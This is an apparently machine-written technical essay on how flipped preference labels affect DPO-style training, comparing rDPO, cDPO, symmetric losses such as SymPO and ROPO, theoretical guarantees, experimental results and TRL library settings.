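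Neither figure is a flip rate. A perfect reward model always picks the better response, so it disagrees with any label that records an annotator's honest preference for the other one. In the running example, it would disagree with 26% of the labels even though the flip rate is 20%, and it would still disagree with 10% if no labels were flipped. The gap can be much larger. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them favored the response with the lower reward. All of those disagreements came from the randomness of preference that DPO already models.

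To find out why the labels and the models disagreed, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators re-examine 40 pairs from each level of agreement and explain their choices. Where all eight models and most of the annotators opposed the original label, 64% of the cases were clearly mislabelled. The others involved subjective questions, different standards, or two bad answers. Even if 64% of all the pairs whose label no model agreed with were mislabelled, that would be only 4.6% of the dataset. Flips on closer pairs would add to this, but they are hard to distinguish from differences in taste. Where the three annotators disagreed with each other, only 2% of the cases were mislabelled.

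Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both repeat the range of 20% to 40%, which appears in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). In that paper, Gao, Alon and Metzler define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts, and collect rates from earlier papers. Their figure for human labels, 19% to 37%, matches *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where two human judges agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% of the time with ties.

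Gao and colleagues attribute these labels to crowd workers, but the judges were mostly graduate students whom the original paper treats as experts. The numbers measure how often two judges disagree, not how often either is wrong. Even if every disagreement were due to an error, judges who each err independently with probability ε would disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% disagreement would imply a flip rate of about 11%.

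Estimates also vary greatly with the dataset and the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the HH labels as noisy and 48% of those in SHP, another human-labelled dataset, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) relabelled HH and reversed about 29% of the training pairs it kept. In two robot-control datasets, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that human labels contradict the task's reward function in 60% and 55% of pairs. People probably judged the robot's movements by different standards from those in the reward function, since a flip rate above 1/2 would mean that reversing every label improves the data.

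Some of the disputed labels are probably mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to reverse 25% of the HH labels and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reversing these labels raised DPO's win rate over the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. This suggests that the model corrected more labels than it made wrong, unless the evaluation was biased toward the same kinds of responses as the model.

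None of these disagreement rates is a safe value for e. A reference model that always picks the better response contradicts a share 1 − p̃ of the labels on a pair, and rDPO's margin becomes infinite when e equals that share. If each pair had its own margin, setting e to the average share over a dataset would therefore make the margin diverge on every pair whose labels are more lopsided than average. For the HH data, Chowdhury and colleagues' 0.1 is a more cautious choice than 0.25.

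## Can a loss tolerate flips without being given the rate?

rDPO and the noisy-label likelihood both need a value for ε, which the noisy labels rarely reveal. A symmetric loss needs no such value, because uniform flips at any rate below 1/2 leave its minimiser unchanged. The catch is that it learns which response is better but not by how much. Plain DPO can also get the order right under heavy flipping, if the preferences are easy to tell apart and training stops early.

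### Why uniform flips don't move the minimum

A loss ℓ is symmetric if the losses for a label and for its opposite always add up to the same constant:

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K.

Let z be the margin of the response that the annotator really preferred. The record is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed otherwise, so the average loss over flips is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

The loss on flipped labels is therefore 1 − 2ε times the loss on clean labels, plus a constant that does not depend on the policy, so both losses have the same minimiser. Throughout training, the average gradient also points in the same direction as it would on clean labels. At ε = 0.2, gradient descent steps are on average 60% as long as on clean labels.

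The logistic loss fails the condition because L(z) + L(−z) rises from 1.39 at a margin of zero to 2.41 at a margin of 2.20. Flips add ε times this sum to the average loss, and this extra term pulls large margins towards zero.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* puts the DPO margin into a symmetric loss and calls the method SymPO. It considers three such losses:

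- **Sigmoid:** σ(−z), the probability that the policy gives to the opposite label.
- **Ramp:** a straight line from 1 at z = −1 down to 0 at z = 1, and flat on either side.
- **Unhinged:** 1 − z, a straight line everywhere. Up to scale and a constant, this is also the limit of rDPO as ε approaches 1/2.

A symmetric loss that curves upwards at z must curve downwards at −z, so only a straight line can be both symmetric and convex. The sigmoid and ramp losses therefore have flat regions where training can stall. If the policy in the running example wrongly gives A a probability of 0.05, the average push back towards A is 0.69 per label under plain DPO, but only 0.02 under the sigmoid loss and zero under the ramp loss.

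### The strength of preferences is lost

Disagreement among annotators enters the loss in the same way as flips. If annotators prefer A with probability p, the average loss at margin z for A is

pℓ(z) + (1 − p)ℓ(−z) = (2p − 1)ℓ(z) + (1 − p)K.

When the preference p is above 1/2, it changes the scale of the loss but not the location of its minimum, which is wherever ℓ is lowest. For the sigmoid loss that is at an infinite margin, and for the ramp loss it is at any margin of 1 or more. A 60/40 pair and a 99/1 pair therefore have the same optimal margins.

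No loss can recover the strength of a preference from the labels on a single pair without being given the flip rate ε. If 74% of the recorded labels favor one response, the clean preference may be 0.74 with no flips, or 0.9 with ε = 0.2. A loss that gives the same margin for a clean preference of 0.9 with and without flips must also give that margin for a clean preference of 0.74, so its margin can't measure the strength of the preference.

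This error does not shrink with more data, and it occurs even when no label is flipped. With β = 1, a policy trained on the ramp loss from a margin of zero stops changing once the better response's odds, relative to the reference policy, have risen by a factor of about 2.7. The right factor is 1.5 for a 60/40 pair and 99 for a 99/1 pair. Plain DPO on flipped labels also gets these factors wrong (1.3 and 3.9 at ε = 0.2), but it still gives the stronger preference the larger factor.

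The random part of the error also remains. With nine labels on the running example's pair, the majority favours the wrong response about 0.1% of the time if the labels are clean and 5.7% of the time at ε = 0.2. When that happens, the sigmoid loss drives the margin to infinity in the wrong direction. More labels make a wrong majority rarer, but flips still raise the number needed.

### One-sided errors

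Annotators may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they reverse a preference for the first response with probability ε₁ and a preference for the second with probability ε₂, both below 1/2. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* argues that this is equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate

ε = πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂,

where π is how often annotators prefer the first response. The proof swaps the two responses in a random half of the pairs. A swap reverses both the label and the sign of the reward difference, so every label's loss stays the same, whatever the loss function. After the swaps, each position wins half the time and both positions have the same overall error rate. In one simulation with π = 0.8, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5, the average rate is 0.1, and the measured loss is indeed the same before and after swapping.

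Symmetric losses are immune to flips only if the overall flip rates are equal and, for any two particular responses, the flip rate is the same whichever is better. The second condition holds only if the original order of the responses was random. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 40% of the time, never reverse a preference for the first response, and reverse 40% of preferences for the second. If A comes first half the time, it wins 44% of the records, as it would with uniform flips at ε = 0.2. If A always comes first, it wins 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 64%, so the records wrongly rank A above B.

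Picking whichever response appears first is therefore harmless if the order is random. Favouring one model's answers regardless of quality is still harmful, because the bias applies in either position. Yet the paper gives an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 as an example of the noise it covers. Its theorem excludes this example because it allows only flip rates below 1/2, and such an annotator reverses every preference for GPT-3.5.

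### From the right ranking to a better policy

The guarantee for SymPO has two steps. The first is that the learned reward ranks the responses correctly. This holds for any loss whose best margin on a single pair has the right sign, a property called classification calibration, provided that:

- annotators prefer the higher-reward response more than half the time,
- every pair of responses has some chance of being compared, and
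- a single reward function can bring the loss to its minimum on all pairs at once.

The second step is that a correctly ranked reward yields a better policy than the reference. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training changes a response's probability. Since w averages 1 under the reference policy, the gain in expected true reward is

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = Cov_ref(r, w).

If w is larger for responses with higher true reward, this covariance is positive unless all the rewards are equal. The gain can be tiny, though, and the result doesn't bound the suboptimality gap, which compares the policy with the best policy rather than with the reference.

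Classification calibration isn't special to symmetric losses. The logistic loss has it too, and uniform flips never move a preference across 1/2, so for a pair with its own margin plain DPO also keeps the right order. The symmetric loss has an advantage when pairs share rewards. Consider four responses:

| Comparison | Clean log-odds | Recorded log-odds at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 6.00 | 1.38 |
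| B over C | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| C over D | 2.20 | 1.05 |

The clean rewards put A above B by 1.61. Suppose annotators mostly compare A with D and the two pairs whose differences add up to B's lead over D, and only rarely compare other pairs, including A with B. Plain DPO on flipped labels then puts B above A by about 0.71, because flips shrink A's single large lead over D far more than the two smaller differences. More data of the same kind doesn't fix the mistake. The ramp loss reaches its minimum only if every pair has the right sign, so with enough data even the rare comparisons of A with B are enough to order them correctly.

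### The MNIST test

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* tests the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The reward of an image is its digit, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model before random flips. A small neural network trains on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes through the data. Accuracy is how often it gives the larger digit the higher reward on new pairs, averaged over five runs:

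| Loss | No flips | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses clearly do better, but the ranking theorem doesn't explain why. It assumes unlimited data, and in that limit the logistic loss would also rank the digits correctly here, because the test compares all pairs of digits about equally often. The cause is more likely memorisation. If the network gives a label a probability of 0.05, that label has a weight of 0.95 under the logistic loss and 0.05 under the sigmoid loss, so the logistic loss pushes the network much harder to fit flipped labels. This would also explain why the two symmetric losses do slightly better even without flips, since about 9% of the clean labels favour the smaller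 digit because the Bradley-Terry model assigns labels probabilistically.

Even with the ramp loss, performance drops by more than 21 points as the flip rate ε rises from 0 to 0.4. The flips don't change the loss's minimiser, but the noise factor at ε = 0.4 is 5, so 10,000 labels with that flip rate carry at most about as much information as 400 clean ones.

The unhinged loss does poorly even on clean labels, probably because it is linear. On average, training pushes each digit's reward in the same direction however large the reward grows. Digits that win more often than they lose are pushed up, and the rest are pushed down. The experiment clips rewards to between −20 and 20, so the best solution gives 20 to every digit from 5 to 9 and −20 to every digit from 0 to 4. This solution gets every comparison between the two groups right but can only guess within a group, so its accuracy is 77.8%,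 almost exactly the measured figure. Flips don't change the solution, but it loses the ranking within each group. The unhinged loss fails the theorem's third condition because its loss on a pair has no minimum.

### ROPO: a sigmoid loss mixed with DPO

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, combine the sigmoid loss with the DPO loss in a method called ROPO. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

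L(z) + ασ(−z),

with α = 14 in their main setting. They worry that the sigmoid loss alone is too cautious on clean data. The DPO term keeps a label's weight from vanishing when the policy disagrees with it. Relative to a label at probability 0.5, a label at 0.05 has a weight of 0.19 under the sigmoid loss and 0.40 under the mix.

Their theorem calls a loss noise-tolerant if its minimiser is the same with and without flips. For uniform flips at any rate below 1/2, they prove this for the sigmoid term, whose best predicted preference is 1 if p is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. The mix also contains the DPO term, which is not noise-tolerant, so the theorem doesn't cover the loss that ROPO actually uses. With unlimited labels on one pair, the predicted preferences are:

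| Loss | p = 0.60, clean | p = 0.60, ε = 0.2 | p = 0.90, clean | p = 0.90, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Mix with α = 14 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mix is much less sensitive to flips than DPO for the 90/10 pair, and its margins stay finite. But it exaggerates both preferences, with or without flips. Liang and colleagues found that the sigmoid term alone beat the best competing method in most of their settings, and that adding the DPO term helped further. In SymPO's own language-model comparison, the pure sigmoid loss scored slightly higher than the mix at every flip rate above zero.

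ROPO also filters the data. It gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, fixes the sum of the weights, and minimises the weighted loss. The optimal weights are 1 for the labels with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest, so the method drops the labels that are least likely under the policy. A rejection-sampling step then draws new responses.

A second result describes when the losses separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Under the sigmoid loss, the policy's predictions can be off by up to 1/2 from their large-data values before an incorrect label can get a lower loss than a correct one. Under DPO, the limit is 0.24 for two 90/10 pairs at ε = 0.2. However, this analysis counts any label for the less popular response as incorrect, so the filter, like deleting minority labels, drops real preferences along with the flips.

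In a test on the HH data, flipped labels did contradict the trained policy more strongly than the others. The difference was smaller at a flip rate of 40% than at 20%, so filtering is less reliable at higher flip rates, where it is needed more. The method also requires choosing what share of the data to filter, instead of specifying ε. Liang and colleagues chose 20% using data without added flips and kept it when they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels.

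### When plain DPO gets the order right anyway

Early in training, flipped labels mostly slow DPO down. They distort the direction of its updates only as the margins grow, so a short training run may need no correction if only the ranking of responses matters.

Im and Li prove a guarantee for this early stage that covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. They assume the language model turns each prompt into a vector of length 1, and that these vectors form two clusters of equal size, each spread around its own mean direction. Each cluster has a different correct response, which is a single token. Each label is flipped with probability ε, and training adjusts only the language model's last layer.

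Early training moves the last layer along the difference between the average vectors of the two recorded groups. If the true cluster averages are m₁ and m₂, flips turn them into (1 − ε)m₁ + εm₂ and εm₁ + (1 − ε)m₂. Their difference is (1 − 2ε)(m₁ − m₂), which is shorter than the clean difference but points the same way. The direction can go wrong only through sampling error, which shrinks as the number of labels N grows. The theorem therefore requires

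ε ≤ 1/2 − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N/N),

where γ measures how tightly the vectors cluster. A supporting lemma uses C = 3/2. With γ = 1, this allows flip rates of up to about 0.13 for 1,000 labels, 0.36 for 10,000 and 0.45 for 100,000. With looser clusters at γ = 1/4, 10,000 labels allow only 0.09.

If the condition holds and the angle between the clusters is large enough, then with high probability the share of new prompts on which the policy favours the wrong response is at most

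c₀ · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where d is the length of the vectors and c₀ is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound. It matters only through the number of labels needed, which grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so the squared noise factor returns even though the loss makes no correction.

The guarantee holds only for a limited number of gradient steps. For DPO, every margin stays below roughly 1 during those steps, well short of the 2.20 that the running example requires. The theorem therefore covers the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference, and it applies only before a model can memorise flipped labels.

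Im and Li also fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes through data from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. Each statement in the data either fits a behaviour or doesn't. For two behaviours, they measured the distance between the average vector of the statements that fit and the average vector of those that don't. For "willingness to make acausal trades" the distance was 18.3, and accuracy fell little until the flip rate was fairly high. For "desire to remove safety precautions" it was 5.1, and accuracy began to fall at low flip rates, almost in a straight line towards 50%. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

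The same ordering appeared across models. An instruction-tuned version of the 8B model had the largest distances and tolerated flips best, while a 3B model had the smallest and tolerated them worst. These models also differ in size and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The experiments also covered only two behaviours, with answers of at most six tokens, which is very different from comparing two full replies to a user.

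Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and using a noise-robust method if the separation is low. This takes little work, but flips multiply the distance between the recorded averages by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.2 a true distance of 18.3 would measure about 11. A low reading can therefore mean that the preferences are hard to tell apart or that many labels are flipped.

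## Do the corrected losses help when language models are trained?

The experimental results are mixed. In a 2024 experiment, rDPO almost completely undid the effect of 40% flipped labels on a simple sentiment task. In a 2025 comparison with a larger model and ordinary chat data, rDPO did no better than plain DPO, even when it was given the exact rate of the added flips. One possible reason is that DPO, cDPO and rDPO all initially update the model in the same direction, but this explains only part of the result.

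### Film reviews with 40% of labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task with a measurable reward. They gave gpt2-large, a small language model, the first 20 tokens of film reviews from the IMDb dataset and trained it to continue them positively. The model wrote four continuations per prompt, which makes six pairs, and a separate sentiment classifier scored them. The experimenters kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, labelled the higher-scoring review as the winner, and then flipped 40% of the labels. They trained on 10,000 pairs. The mean reward of the reviews written by the trained models was:

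| Training steps | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

DPO trained on the unflipped labels also reached 0.99, so by this measure the flips did not hurt rDPO's result. The reported standard deviations (0.32 for DPO at step 1,000) are what we would get if 88% of the reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. They therefore measure variation between reviews, not how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

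This task suits rDPO unusually well. Before the flips, the higher-scoring review is always preferred, so p = 1 and the correct margin is infinite. rDPO constantly pushes towards larger margins, which is a risk on other data but is correct here. The reward also depends almost entirely on one feature, sentiment, so the flips average out across prompts.

The bias of plain DPO explains the order of the results better than their size. With p = 1 and ε = 0.4, 60% of the recorded labels favour the better review, and DPO's margin should settle at 0.41. Training used β = 0.1, so this margin multiplies the odds of a positive review by e^(margin/β), or about 58. If half of the starting model's reviews were positive, 98% should be positive after training, but DPO reached only about 88%. The same calculation gives 69% for cDPO, which did better. DPO's drop to 0.72 at step 400 and its later recovery suggest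 that unstable training was part of the problem. The learning rate was 0.001, which is 200 times the rate in the later comparison with a larger model.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the flipped labels and optimised the policy with PPO. The mean reward was 0.94 with the rDPO loss, 0.87 with the cDPO loss and 0.78 with the ordinary loss. They describe the pattern as similar to the one for DPO, but label smoothing raised the reward here and lowered it when the policy trained directly on the pairs. The IMDb results therefore don't settle whether smoothing helps.

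### Anthropic's HH data without added flips

The second test used the HH dataset as it is, so the only errors were those already in the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to the dataset's chosen reply, and reported the improvement in this win rate over the starting model:

| Model and judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large, judged by Llama-2-13b-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
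| Llama-2-7b, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO came first with both models, but the comparison favoured it. The assumed rate of 0.1 was the best of four values for rDPO, and cDPO then had to use the same value. Cross-validation would normally give each method its own value, and the best smoothing rate for cDPO may well be different. The tuning and the win rates also both drew on the test set. The paper calls rDPO's lead significant but gives no error bars for these figures. The lead of about two points with gpt2-large could easily be chance, while the lead of more than five points with Llama-2-7b is more convincing.

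### A larger comparison finds no gain

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* compares the losses on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model first trained on the chosen responses alone, and then on 20,000 preference pairs from either HH or UltraFeedback. Each stage was one pass through the data. cDPO and rDPO received the exact rate of the added flips. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's response was more helpful than a reference response, on 1,024 test prompts. The win rates, in percent, were:

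| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
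| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

Without added flips, DPO, cDPO and rDPO are the same loss, and their win rates differ by at most 0.2 points. With 40% flips, rDPO is 0.1 points above DPO on HH and 0.3 points below it on UltraFeedback. Both methods lost about five points on each dataset. If rDPO had undone the flips, its win rates would have stayed near 84.4 on HH and 60.4 on UltraFeedback.

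The sigmoid loss did better, beating DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback when 40% of the labels were flipped. But it was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, so only about half of its lead comes from resisting added flips better. The rest could come from better handling of errors already in the data, or from the sigmoid loss suiting this model and learning rate better.

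Each figure is an average over ten rounds of generating responses, with a standard deviation of about one to two points. The significance tests therefore account for randomness in sampling responses but not in training. A second training run with a different data order could change the small differences between losses.

### Do the losses start out the same?

At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the gradients of DPO, cDPO and rDPO differ only in length. At ε = 0.4 every label has a weight of 0.5 under DPO, 0.1 under cDPO and 2.5 under rDPO, so rDPO's gradient is 25 times as long as cDPO's.

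Common optimisers remove most of this difference in length. AdamW is the default for DPO in the open-source library TRL, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so multiplying every gradient by 25 leaves the steps almost unchanged. TRL also shortens any gradient longer than 1 by default, which further reduces the difference. DPO, cDPO and rDPO would have taken nearly the same first steps if the Llama runs used such an optimiser, and a short run might end before they diverged.

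This cause is derived rather than measured, but we can check it against the results. As margins grow, the losses start to weight labels differently. The table gives each label's weight at ε = 0.4, relative to its weight at a margin of zero. A negative margin means the label contradicts the policy.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.91 | 5.53 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 3.31 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
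| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | −1.31 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −3.53 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

rDPO puts more absolute weight than DPO on labels that contradict the policy, but less weight relative to the other labels. DPO weights a contradicting label at a margin of −3 20 times as heavily as an agreeing label at a margin of 3, while rDPO weights it only 1.4 times as heavily. Only the relative weights matter if the optimiser ignores the gradient's overall length.

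The IMDb experiment fits the explanation. AdamW changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. By step 200, when the losses had already produced different rewards, each gpt2-large parameter could have moved about 64 times as far as a Llama parameter could in all 625 steps of its run. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but the IMDb run probably took far fewer steps to leave the region where the losses agree.

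Short training explains the sigmoid loss's results less well. That loss also gives every label the same weight at the start, so it would have matched DPO if the margins had stayed close to zero. It beat DPO by several points, so the margins must have grown enough for the shape of the loss to matter. At margins around 1, rDPO's weights are more like the sigmoid loss's than like DPO's, so short training alone can't easily explain why rDPO's win rates matched DPO's.

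*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* prints the rDPO loss in its appendix with a minus sign where a plus sign belongs, which adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. The result is the cDPO loss multiplied by c, which AdamW would train almost exactly like cDPO. If the experiments used this formula, they never tested rDPO. The appendix also swaps the two weights in the cDPO loss, and with no flips that version would train the model towards the rejected responses. The win rate of 84.3% for cDPO shows that the experiments did not use that version, so they may not have used the printed rDPO formula either. The published code should show which rDPO loss they used.

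A more direct test of the explanation would be to record the margins during training, which TRL does automatically, and repeat the comparison with longer runs. If the explanation is right, the three losses should give similar policies while the margins are small and different ones later.

### Flips also remove information

Even when implemented correctly, rDPO can't recover the information lost to flipped labels. At ε = 0.4, 20,000 labels carry at most as much information as 800 clean ones. rDPO reduces bias but not random error, which may matter more with so little information.

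Experiments on plain DPO by Gao and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and reply helpfully in dialogues. A larger model, trained on human preferences, served as the true reward and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers then flipped a chosen share of the labels and measured how often the trained model's response had a higher true reward than the starting model's.

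When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a flip rate of 45%, where the win rate was above 50%, but made it slightly worse at a flip rate of 50%.

The noise factor offers a plausible reason for this shape. The share of information that survives is at most (1 − 2ε)²:

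| Flip rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information left, at most | 64% | 36% | 16% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Raising the flip rate from zero to 10% removes about a third of the information in the labels, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. A model that has more labels than it needs can lose a third of them without much harm. This would also explain why flips did so little damage to rDPO on IMDb, where even a few hundred clean labels may be enough to learn that positive reviews are preferred.

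Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the damage without changing the loss. A larger β did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, and more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly hurt. They also filtered out pairs with similar true rewards. This helped when the labelling errors came from Bradley-Terry randomness or an inaccurate reward model, because those errors are most common on such pairs. It did not help with uniform flips, which are equally common on all pairs, because filtering removed data without lowering the error rate.

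Other filters target labels that seem wrong instead of pairs that are close. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods for cleaning preference data on a common benchmark. Such methods can remove uniform flips if they have a good independent judge of the responses, but they may also remove honest minority preferences.

### Adding flips to labels that already contain errors

HH and UltraFeedback contain errors before anyone adds flips. If the existing errors are uniform flips at rate ε₀ and the experimenter adds flips at rate ε₁, the total rate ε satisfies

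1 − 2ε = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2ε₁).

With ε₀ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.2, the total flip rate is 0.26, but an experimenter who gives rDPO "the true rate" supplies only 0.2. With enough data, rDPO then recovers the preferences in the original labels, including their errors, rather than the annotators' true preferences. This is the safer kind of mistake, since the assumed rate is too low rather than too high.

The test still shows whether a correction can restore performance to its level before the added flips, and in the Llama comparison rDPO failed to do so. This result holds even if some of the original labels were wrong, but interpreting its size requires knowing how much the preference training contributed. The starting model was already instruction-tuned and had trained on the chosen responses, and no win rate was published for it at that stage. The loss of five points could therefore be most of what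 the preference training gained, or only a small part.

Tests with added flips are much weaker evidence of how a correction handles the errors already in the data. Cao and colleagues attribute such errors to annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile feedback. With such varied causes, there is little reason to expect every label to be equally likely to be wrong. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, whose errors are more likely to be consistent preferences for certain styles than random slips. A model trained with a loss that tolerates added flips perfectly could still learn those preferences. Tests in which some pairs are more likely to be flipped than others, such as those for PLC-DPO, come closer to real labelling errors.

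The HH experiment without added flips tests real label errors more directly, but the true labels are unknown, so only the win rate can show whether the correction worked. rDPO might also have won there for reasons unrelated to noise, such as larger margins that the judge favored. Comparing rDPO with plain DPO at several learning rates and values of β would help separate these explanations.

### The losses in current software

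People who want to try these losses can usually use an existing implementation. According to Hugging Face's 2024 *TRL documentation*, setting `label_smoothing` above zero turned DPO into cDPO, and also setting `loss_type="robust"` selected rDPO.

As of release 1.10, Hugging Face's documentation still lists rDPO as "robust", with `label_smoothing` as the flip rate, but it no longer lists cDPO among the losses. The description of `label_smoothing` now mentions only rDPO and EXO, another preference loss. The settings in older cDPO recipes may therefore now give plain DPO, so anyone using them may want to check the code of their version.

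A few other details are easy to miss:

- The default value of `label_smoothing` is zero, so choosing "robust" without setting it gives plain DPO.
- The documentation gives 0.1 as the typical value recommended by the rDPO paper, but that value was tuned on HH and may not suit other datasets.
- The loss called "sigmoid" in TRL is the ordinary DPO loss. It isn't the symmetric sigmoid loss from the Llama comparison, and neither that loss nor the noisy-label likelihood is in the list.
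- By default, TRL makes three passes through the data. The experiments above made one or two, and extra passes give rDPO more time to push memorised pairs towards infinite margins.

PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, which is based on an earlier version of TRL's code, has the smoothing setting but no "robust" option. EasyDeL, another training library, has both. EasyDeL's description of `label_smoothing` as a way to prevent overconfidence is correct for cDPO but not for rDPO, where a higher flip rate in the loss makes the policy more confident.

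## What if some pairs are flipped more often than others?

Annotators probably make more mistakes on two long technical answers than on two one-line answers, so a single flip rate for a whole dataset is unrealistic. With instance-dependent noise, each pair x (a prompt with its two responses) has its own flip rate ε(x), and the noisy preference probability becomes

p̃ = ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x))p.

The harm depends on which pairs are flipped more often. If they are mostly near-ties, the flips mainly weaken the learned preferences. If they are mostly clear-cut pairs, DPO can rank responses wrongly, even if most labels on every pair are right. If the flip rate is above 1/2, the worse response is labeled as preferred more often than the better one. In the last two cases, more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Several methods try to estimate the flip rate ε(x), but the labels alone don't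 determine it.

### Flips on near-ties

Im and Li's second noise model, which draws each label with probability σ(reward difference/ω), is a case of instance-dependent flips. Solving the formula above for the flip rate gives

ε(x) = (p − p̃)/(2p − 1).

For ω = 2, the rates are:

| Clean preference p | Clean log-odds | Recorded preference p̃ | Recorded log-odds | Flip rate ε(x) | rDPO's target at a constant 17% |
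|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 19% | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 8% | 1.12 |

All the log-odds halve, so the recorded preferences still fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every reward halved. Plain DPO still ranks all the responses correctly, and halving β restores the policy that clean labels would have given. Since people tune β anyway, they may remove much of this noise without knowing it is there. Uniform flips are harder to undo, because no single β corrects for them.

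A constant-rate correction would be harmful here. With the rate set to 17%, the average for the three pairs, rDPO leaves the 60/40 preference slightly too weak and gives the 99/1 preference a target above 1, which no finite margin can reach.

Im and Li extend their guarantee for early training to this noise model by converting ω into an equivalent flip rate. The conversion adds errors of order 1/d, where d is the dimension of the model's internal vectors. These errors are negligible for a Llama model with d = 4,096. In their fine-tuning experiments with uncertain labels, as in those with uniform flips, accuracy stayed high for longer when the two kinds of statement were easier to tell apart.

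Real mistakes on near-ties won't follow this formula exactly, so they may reverse the order of two close responses. But if annotators prefer one response 52 to 48, the reward difference is only 0.08, so a policy that picks the wrong one loses very little reward.

### Three responses and one noisy pair

Now suppose that only labels for a clear-cut pair, A and C, are flipped, at a rate of 45%. Before any flips, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 90% of the time and B to C 85.7% of the time. These preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

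| Comparison | Clean preference | Flip rate | Recorded preference | Preference plain DPO learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 45% | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| B over C | 0.857 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.72 |

DPO ranks B above A, even though the recorded labels for every pair favor the truly preferred response more than half the time and the labels for A against B contain no flips.

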